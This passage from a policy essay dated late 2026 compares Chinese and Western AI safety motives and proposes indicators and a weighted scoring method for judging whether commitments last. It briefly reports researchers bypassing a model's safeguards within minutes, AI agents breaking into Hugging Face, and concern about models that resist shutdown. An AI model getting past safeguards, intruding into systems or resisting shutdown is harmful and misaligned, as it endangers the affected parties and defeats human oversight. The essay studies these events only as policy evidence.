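Singer et al. show how an idea could travel this way. After Britain and the United States founded their institutes, Chinese experts wanted one too, as several said in reply to Max Tegmark at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Eight months later they launched the China AI Safety and Development Association and, in an accompanying document, asked for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic risks.

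But officials can borrow a phrase without sharing the belief behind it. In early 2024 and again in early 2026, Sheehan asked about a dozen influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank a list of risks. *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* reports that the 2026 respondents ranked misinformation and unemployment far above every other risk, including catastrophic risk. Sheehan calls the surveys "very unscientific". Geopolitechs, whose author takes part in unofficial dialogues, described a similar impression in May 2026. Americans wanted to discuss deceptive models and loss of control, while the Chinese side was more interested in chip restrictions, content rules and copyright.

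Views may have changed since then. After that summer's incidents, Matt Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that much of the Chinese policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright. Some influential members said they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing.

### Influence abroad

A less flattering explanation is that talking about safety wins China support in places where the United States has stopped leading. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), published by an Australian think tank, argues that Beijing wants to look responsible while it catches up on the technology and spreads its illiberal values.

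The association's name and website fit this view. "Safety" comes before "development" in the English name but after it in the Chinese name, and in mid-2025 the website was only in English. China also founded WAICO but stayed out of the Finland-Norway and Paris calls, which others led. A government that cared only about the danger might have joined them.

China Media Project argues that the American retreat did not make Beijing's words more sincere. Its researchers bypassed a model's safeguards in five minutes, whereas British government testers had needed up to seven hours with some models. The researchers asked why a country so keen to regulate AI lagged on such a basic problem.

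Still, the search for influence does not explain the timing or the audience of some important texts. The party called for AI safety oversight in July 2024, when Biden was still president and Washington had not withdrawn from anything. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 also criticised open models, and criticising China's most successful AI export does little to improve the country's image.

### Caution from behind

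A country that is behind in a race loses little by urging everyone to be careful, since the leader would have to give up more. In an interview with Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says that Chinese companies, for their part, see themselves as fast followers and expect to use the safety and security work that American companies do first. This would help explain why Chinese companies published so little safety research of their own.

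If this were the main motive, Chinese warnings should fade as Chinese models catch up. Most of the estimates that Geopolitechs collected in May 2026 placed Chinese models six to twelve months behind the best American ones, and the gap was closing. Yet official Chinese warnings became stronger that year. Chinese diplomats had also rarely asked anyone to slow down.

Beijing's reaction to Amodei's proposal is harder to interpret. Chinese state media attacked the idea of an American slowdown, though a country that was behind should have welcomed it. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China as it caught up. But Amodei's plan included export controls, so their reaction does not show how Beijing would respond to an equal slowdown. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm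 Omdia, doubted that China would accept a pause shaped by American companies. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports his view that Beijing has no interest in endangering its progress after years spent narrowing the gap. Catching up may therefore make Chinese officials both more worried and less willing to stop.

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, predict nearly the opposite of the follower theory. They argue that the party loosens its rules when it feels behind and tightens them when it feels strong. Between 2020 and 2022, Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition and the economy seemed healthy, so officials cracked down on technology companies. ChatGPT then showed that China had fallen behind, just as growth slowed. Regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI, which had required all training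 data to be true and accurate. After DeepSeek's success in 2025, the party felt strong again, but the economy was still weak, so Singer and Sheehan could not say which way policy would go.

### Information control and cyberattacks

The same history supports the view that the party mainly wants to control information. Singer and Sheehan conclude that the crackdown years made content control the highest priority of Chinese AI policy, and most binding rules still reflect this. In early 2025, provincial officials reportedly screened DeepSeek's investors, and some of its employees gave up their passports. These measures protect the state's control over the company but do not make its models safer.

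However, the party wanted to control information long before 2024, so this motive alone cannot explain a later change. Chatbots may even worry censors less than social media does. Singer and Sheehan point out that a chatbot's mistake about Taiwan reaches one user, while a viral post can reach millions.

The hacking abilities of American models better explain what happened in 2026. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reported that these abilities were leading Beijing to see the dangers differently. Geopolitechs compares Claude Mythos to the Cuban Missile Crisis and Chernobyl, which frightened governments into making rules after years of abstract debate. The dates fit, since Trump and Xi discussed guardrails a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, and Chen Yixin later named the model in his essay. But a threat that appeared in 2026 cannot explain the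 warnings of 2021 to 2025, and fear of foreign hackers would not lead officials to worry about Chinese models that resist shutdown.

### How to tell the Chinese motives apart

The table gives an observation that would favour each explanation over the others.

| Main motive | What to expect |
|---|---|
| Belief in the experts' warnings | Officials require tests for weapons assistance and loss of control, even for models that companies use only internally and even if this slows Chinese developers |
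| Influence abroad | Speeches to foreigners become milder once Washington takes part again, while domestic rules stay the same |
| Caution from behind | Warnings fade as Chinese models draw level, and officials begin to oppose limits on the leader |
| Control of information | New binding rules cover content, data and users' identities, but not models that the public never sees |
| Fear of cyberattack | Officials concentrate on hacking, neglect biology and self-improvement, and relax once Chinese defenders have equally good tools |

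By December 2026, the evidence counted most clearly against the idea that China was cautious mainly because it was behind. It also counted somewhat against influence as a motive, because the party's own journal still published its warning about human survival in November, after Washington had resumed talks in September. But officials had not required any of the tests in the first row. Belief in the experts' warnings therefore explains what Chinese leaders say better than it explains their laws.

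Sheehan's work on unemployment suggests that public outcry over a specific event might turn concern into law. Several policy experts told him that Chinese officials began to take job losses seriously after an online outcry in 2024 over driverless taxis in Wuhan. If officials respond to severe risks in the same way, an accident with a Chinese model could do more to bring about legislation than another joint statement by scientists.

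### The Western turn of 2025

In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), the political scientist Rob Reich attributed the new mood in Paris to French and European ambition, the open-source movement, and the success of DeepSeek. His colleague Russell Wald pointed to the new priorities in Washington.

The change of government in the United States clearly explains the repeal of Biden's order. It does not explain why France moved safety down the agenda, why Britain's Labour government delayed the law it had promised, or why the president who repealed the order intervened in the release of frontier models in 2026. If the party in power mattered most, American policy should change again with the next president, even if the models and their dangers stay much the same.

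Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* puts more weight on industry. American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when Beijing published a national plan to lead the world in AI. Technology companies later used the idea of a race to argue for lighter regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how this argument reinforces itself, because each country can cite the other's weak rules as a reason to weaken its own. In China too, American chip restrictions have reduced the government's incentive to regulate strictly, according to the University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*, a summary of the legal scholar's research.

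Lobbying cannot be the whole explanation either. The Senate overwhelmingly rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, and in 2026 the Trump administration held back finished models and turned down the slowdown that company leaders had publicly requested. But what companies ask for in public may differ from what they lobby for in private. A good test is whether companies that call for a slowdown also support bills that would require one.

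Europe worried about falling behind both the United States and China. Chinese visitors to the Paris summit noticed that the EU now seemed ready to join the race to develop AI, according to notes Geopolitechs published afterwards. This fits Macron's investment announcement and the delay to the EU's high-risk rules. It fits less well with the EU's decision to keep its duties for the most capable models, though few European companies build such models. If competitiveness is the stronger motive, the EU should face pressure to relax those duties once Europe has more frontier developers to protect.

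### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek was a little-known start-up linked to a Chinese hedge fund when it released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as the best American models, apparently at a fraction of the cost, and the news shook financial markets around the world. Many Americans had assumed they had a comfortable lead, and with a rival so close, safety rules looked like a handicap.

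In China the same event raised confidence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, soon met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. If Singer and Sheehan are right that the party regulates more when it feels strong, the same model could have pushed the two countries in opposite directions, which would look much like trading places.

DeepSeek probably strengthened changes that had already begun. Trump repealed Biden's order and Ding Xuexiang gave his speech about brakes before the markets reacted to DeepSeek. Close competition from China also does not always make Washington less cautious. In 2026 Chinese models were close behind again, and the Trump administration became more interested in safety talks.

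Geopolitechs suggests that once a model is dangerous enough, a government has a selfish reason to want its rival to be careful too. If the United States reviews its most dangerous models before release, its companies lose time, so it wants China to do the same. And if the United States restricts access to a hacking model but a Chinese company releases an equivalent, terrorists and criminals can use that one.

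### The return of risk in 2026

Some Chinese visitors to Paris had expected the safety debate to cool until scientists could show that severe risks were imminent or already happening. Mythos and the break-ins by AI agents provided much of that evidence. The June 2026 American order and the Finland-Norway call followed within months of such events.

The explanation based on incidents accounts for both what governments did and what they left out. For example, the American benchmark covers only hacking, the danger officials had just seen. But this explanation does not account for the EU's Code of Practice or California's law, both from 2025. If incidents are the main cause, official interest should fall after a quiet year and rise after the next accident.

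Public opinion may make Western concern more durable. Lawfare cites a survey in which 35 percent of American respondents and 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks. American politicians have to answer to worried voters, while Chinese leaders face less public resistance to AI.

### Several motives at once

The explanations for China's change are more convincing together than separately. Scientists supplied the ideas, and the government gave them an official platform because it wanted a seat in global talks. In 2026, AI models capable of hacking gave the security ministries their own reason to care. In the West, the change of US president and fear of China explain much of the shift in 2025, and the incidents explain most of what followed.

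A commitment made for strategic reasons can still improve safety. During the Cold War, as Sheehan recalls, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear explosions. It did so to protect itself, but the weapons still became safer. Similarly, even if China made developers test their models for hacking abilities only to impress other governments, the tests could still find a dangerous model. The motive matters more in predicting when a government might stop testing. A government that tests models to win influence may lose interest when nobody abroad is watching, whereas one that fears the models has a reason to continue.

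## How to tell whether the change will last

A government's commitment to AI safety is durable if it survives a change of leaders, a cost to industry and a shift in relative power. A commitment that has faced none of these may still last, but nobody can know yet.

Some commitments have already been tested. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. Several American companies weakened their promises to pause because rivals might not pause too. But EU lawmakers left the duties for the most capable models unchanged when they delayed other parts of the AI Act.

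China's position is the hardest to judge. Xi has led the Communist Party since 2012, and his warnings about loss of control have put little burden on Chinese developers. Chinese models still trail American ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how countries might enter and leave such agreements, assumes an American lead of about seven months. If China took the lead, or fell two years behind, outsiders could see whether either government's interest in safety depends on whether it is ahead or behind.

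### Costly signals and credible commitments

Political scientists have long studied how one government can tell whether another means what it says. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that states can make their commitments more believable by tying their own hands (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when breaking their word would hurt them later, for instance because voters would punish them. They sink costs when they bear the cost up front, as when they mobilise troops.

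Outsiders can more easily tell governments that care about a risk from those that only want to look responsible when acting on the risk requires a sacrifice. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth 2 points to any government, and safer AI is worth another 5 to a government that is really worried. Both kinds of government will give speeches, because a speech requires almost no sacrifice. But only the worried government would pass a law that sets the country's own developers back 4 points, because it would end up 3 points better off, while the unworried one would end up 2 points worse off.

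This reasoning works only if the government's own side bears the burden. American chip controls, for example, are weak evidence of whether Washington would slow its own companies.

CSET has applied these ideas to AI and lists two further kinds of cost. Governments and companies bear the first kind in instalments, for example by continuing to verify what AI systems can do. They can recover the second kind over time, such as an investment in models that are easier to interpret.

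A sacrifice can show that a government is sincere without making its policy last. The political scientist Lisa L. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, complained that scholars had often confused signalling with commitment. A signal shows others what a government wants now, while a commitment makes it harder to change course later. Britain's spending on its AI Security Institute in 2025 is good evidence of what ministers wanted that year, but it would not stop a later government from closing the institute. A law offers more protection because a parliament has to repeal it in public.

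Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe two reasons why even sincere commitments may fail. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, but both problems also apply to safety policy:

- In a "type shift", the people in charge change, or the same people come to want something else.
- In a "power shift", a country becomes so strong that the old penalties for breaking a promise no longer matter to it.

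They class private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk", which proves little because it is so easy to offer. But they also think that officials who emphasise the same goals over several years tell outsiders something about their priorities. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, goes further, using a formal model to show that even cheap talk can be informative, because states know that changing how others see their intentions is dangerous. Xi's warnings therefore deserve some weight. Other governments can quote them back to Beijing, and Chinese officials who want stricter rules can cite them at home.

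### Seven indicators

The indicators below give the most weight to acts that are expensive or hard to reverse. An analyst could score them every year using the same definitions.

1. Binding duties on severe risk. Count duties in force that deal with weapons assistance, large cyberattacks or loss of control and carry a penalty. Note separately whether they cover models that a company uses only internally.
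2. Enforcement. Record formal requests for information, investigations, lawsuits, orders and fines under each power. An order to change a model should count for much more than a letter.
3. Staff and budget of testing bodies. Count the technical staff who test frontier models, and track spending after inflation. Record whether the body can demand access or has to ask for it.
4. Published severe-risk tests. Calculate the share of a country's frontier models that come with a report on severe risks by the day of release. Give more credit if outsiders ran the tests.
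5. Releases that a government or company delayed or restricted for safety. Record who decided, how long the restriction lasted and whether anyone published the evidence.
6. Positions across successive summits. Compare what a government signs from one year to the next, and check whether the texts still name severe risks. A signature on a vague declaration counts for little.
7. Support across parties or ministries. In a democracy, use votes and sponsors from more than one party. In China, see whether the planning commission and the industry ministry, which want AI to spread quickly, put their names to binding rules on severe risks.

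The first and last indicators are the most relevant to a change of leaders. Enforcement and restricted releases show whether a commitment holds when it costs industry money. No single indicator can measure a shift in relative power, so an analyst would have to compare all seven before and after the gap between American and Chinese models changes.

### Readings in December 2026

| Government | Would count for a lasting change | Would count against | Present reading |
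|---|---|---|---|
| China | A legal duty to test for weapons assistance and loss of control, even for internal models | Warnings fade as Chinese models draw level | Strong words, no such duty |
| US federal government | A safety law that passes with votes from both parties | The next president drops the current controls, or officials use them to punish disfavoured companies | Forceful but discretionary |
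| US states | Penalties under the new frontier laws that courts uphold | Congress overrides the laws without an equal replacement | Binding but light, barely tested |
| European Union | A formal case that forces a developer to reduce a severe risk | Lawmakers delay or weaken the duties for the most capable models | Strongest law, no formal case yet |
| Britain | The long-promised law, with a power to demand access to models | Cuts to the AI Security Institute, or developers that withdraw access | Strong testing, no law |

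California has come closest to taking a developer to court. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, the state's frontier safety law, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation. His office subpoenaed the company in late September, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

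Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and calling it a public nuisance, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from practices he considers risky. That could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Because nuisance and deception claims do not depend on a frontier safety law, the suit is better evidence that California will act against a developer than that SB 53 works.

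*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California still has to settle important details of SB 53, such as which companies it should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. The report recommends that the state ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. These choices could make the law much stronger or weaker without any change to its text.

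The EU's AI Office took only three weeks to send its first formal requests for information, Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. He wanted the office to use its powers more actively, 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

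Support from both parties is easier to find in the American states than in Congress. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general asked Congress not to override state AI laws, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Their letter stressed risks to children, so it shows support for the states' right to regulate AI more than for frontier safety.

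The response to the Hugging Face breach is more relevant. Fifteen states, including Pennsylvania under its Republican attorney general, wanted answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the centre-right think tank AEI, also supports laws that make developers disclose their safety practices.

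But agreement between the parties can also weaken state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan presented in June. Trahan later dropped the idea of overriding stronger state rules. An analyst should therefore record what the parties agree on as well as whether they agree.

### A scoring example

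Analysts can reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence, depending on how much weight they give speeches. An analyst might score China, the US federal government and the EU out of ten in each of three categories: speeches and declarations, binding law on severe risks, and conduct (tests, enforcement and restricted releases). The points and weights here are illustrative.

The analyst gives China 8 for speeches because of Xi's warnings and the AI Safety Governance Framework, but only 1 for law. Washington gets 2 for speeches because Trump called existential risk a "hoax". It also gets 2 for law because it used export rules to control a model but has no frontier safety law. Washington has tested models and held some back, so it scores higher on conduct. The EU gets 8 for law. It gets 4 for conduct because it has sent many questions but opened no formal case.

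The analyst then adds up the points twice. The first time, speeches count for 60 percent of the total, law for 10 percent and conduct for 30 percent. The second time, speeches count for 10 percent and law for 60 percent, while conduct stays at 30 percent.

| Government | Speeches | Law | Conduct | Total with speeches at 60% | Total with law at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
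| US federal government | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| European Union | 7 | 8 | 4 | 6.2 | 6.7 |

China's first total, for example, is 0.6 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8. Weighting speeches heavily puts China well ahead of Washington, so the two seem to have traded places, but China falls behind if law gets the heavy weight instead. If conduct stays at 30 percent of the total, China is ahead whenever speeches make up more than about 23 percent.

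The second result is fragile. Another analyst might score Washington zero on law, because Congress did not write the export rules for this purpose, and that would lower its total to 2.0, just below China's. The EU's position is more secure, since China passes it only if speeches get more than 65 percent of the weight, which leaves less than 5 percent for law. On these scores, the claim that China overtook "the West" depends heavily on treating Washington as the whole of the West.

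Analysts should choose their weights before they see the scores, or they may pick the ones that give the answer they expected. A single year's total can't show whether a change will last, so it is more useful to compare a government's scores before and after a new leader takes office, an expensive rule takes effect or a rival catches up.

### Faults of the method

Secrecy makes several indicators unreliable because public documents omit classified benchmarks and unpublished tests. But giving credit for secret work would reward anyone who merely claims to have done it. One compromise is to mark such cases as unknown and calculate the total twice, once with low guesses for them and once with high guesses.

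Translation can also change a score. Because *anquan* is ambiguous, a new "AI safety" duty could turn out to be a rule on forbidden content. Analysts should read the original Chinese text to see what it requires companies to do, and check whether officials wrote the English version for foreign readers.

Enforcement needs its own indicator because some laws look strong but officials never enforce them. The EU told member states to name a single contact point for AI supervision by August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight had notified the Commission, according to 高. This delay mostly affects everyday uses of AI, since the Commission supervises the most capable models itself.

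Enforcement counts are also an imperfect measure because investigations usually follow accidents. The count may rise because models have become more dangerous and fall because nothing went wrong that year. A better measure is the share of known serious incidents that led to an official response, along with how long the response took. This still favours countries where companies hide incidents, since hidden incidents aren't counted.

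A restricted release can also have little to do with safety. American officials may have forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos partly to punish the company. A restriction should count fully as a safety measure only if officials publish evidence of the danger and treat similar models alike.

Finally, people disagree about how convincing a signal is. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that both of Fearon's kinds of signal changed their assessment of a country's resolve. But how credible the members found the signals depended on their general views of foreign policy. An American official who distrusts Beijing might therefore dismiss even a strict Chinese law. Publishing each indicator's score separately would at least let readers see where they disagree.

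### Dated tests in 2027 and 2028

Several events in the next two years will test these commitments. The dates in the table are fixed.

| Date | Event | What would suggest a lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York's frontier AI law and most of Illinois's take effect | Regulators check developers' safety plans and penalise serious gaps |
| 21–22 June 2027 | AI summit in Geneva | The closing text names severe risks, and the United States and China both sign |
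| 2 August 2027 | The EU's model duties begin to cover models released before August 2025 | The Commission keeps the deadline and checks the older models |
| 2 December 2027 | The EU's delayed rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, take effect | Lawmakers do not delay them again, though this says little about severe risks |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's yearly outside audits begin | Auditors report failures as well as successes |
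| 7 November 2028 | US presidential election | The winner, who takes office in January 2029, keeps or strengthens federal controls |

The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates of the Geneva summit in July 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He named surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as threats. Switzerland wants the summit to help all countries, including developing ones, take part in AI. If the hosts keep to these themes, severe risks may get little attention, as they did in New Delhi.

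The new US Congress, which begins in early January 2027, will partly test whether the change can survive new leaders, because Democrats will control both chambers while Trump remains president. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the new majority could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe, but would not end the patchwork of state laws. A later president would find it much harder to undo a law than an executive order, but passing a law would require either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

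Some important tests don't have exact dates yet. Britain hopes to get its safety compact agreed during its G20 presidency in 2027. China's Communist Party is due to hold its next five-yearly congress in the second half of that year. If Xi stays on, observers will learn little from the congress about whether his warnings would outlast him, though it may change which officials supervise AI.

The next version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework could be more informative. The first three all appeared in September, so a fourth may follow in September 2027. If officials have made any of the current advice on loss of control a legal duty by then, that would be a good sign that the change will last, especially if Chinese models have nearly caught up with Western ones.
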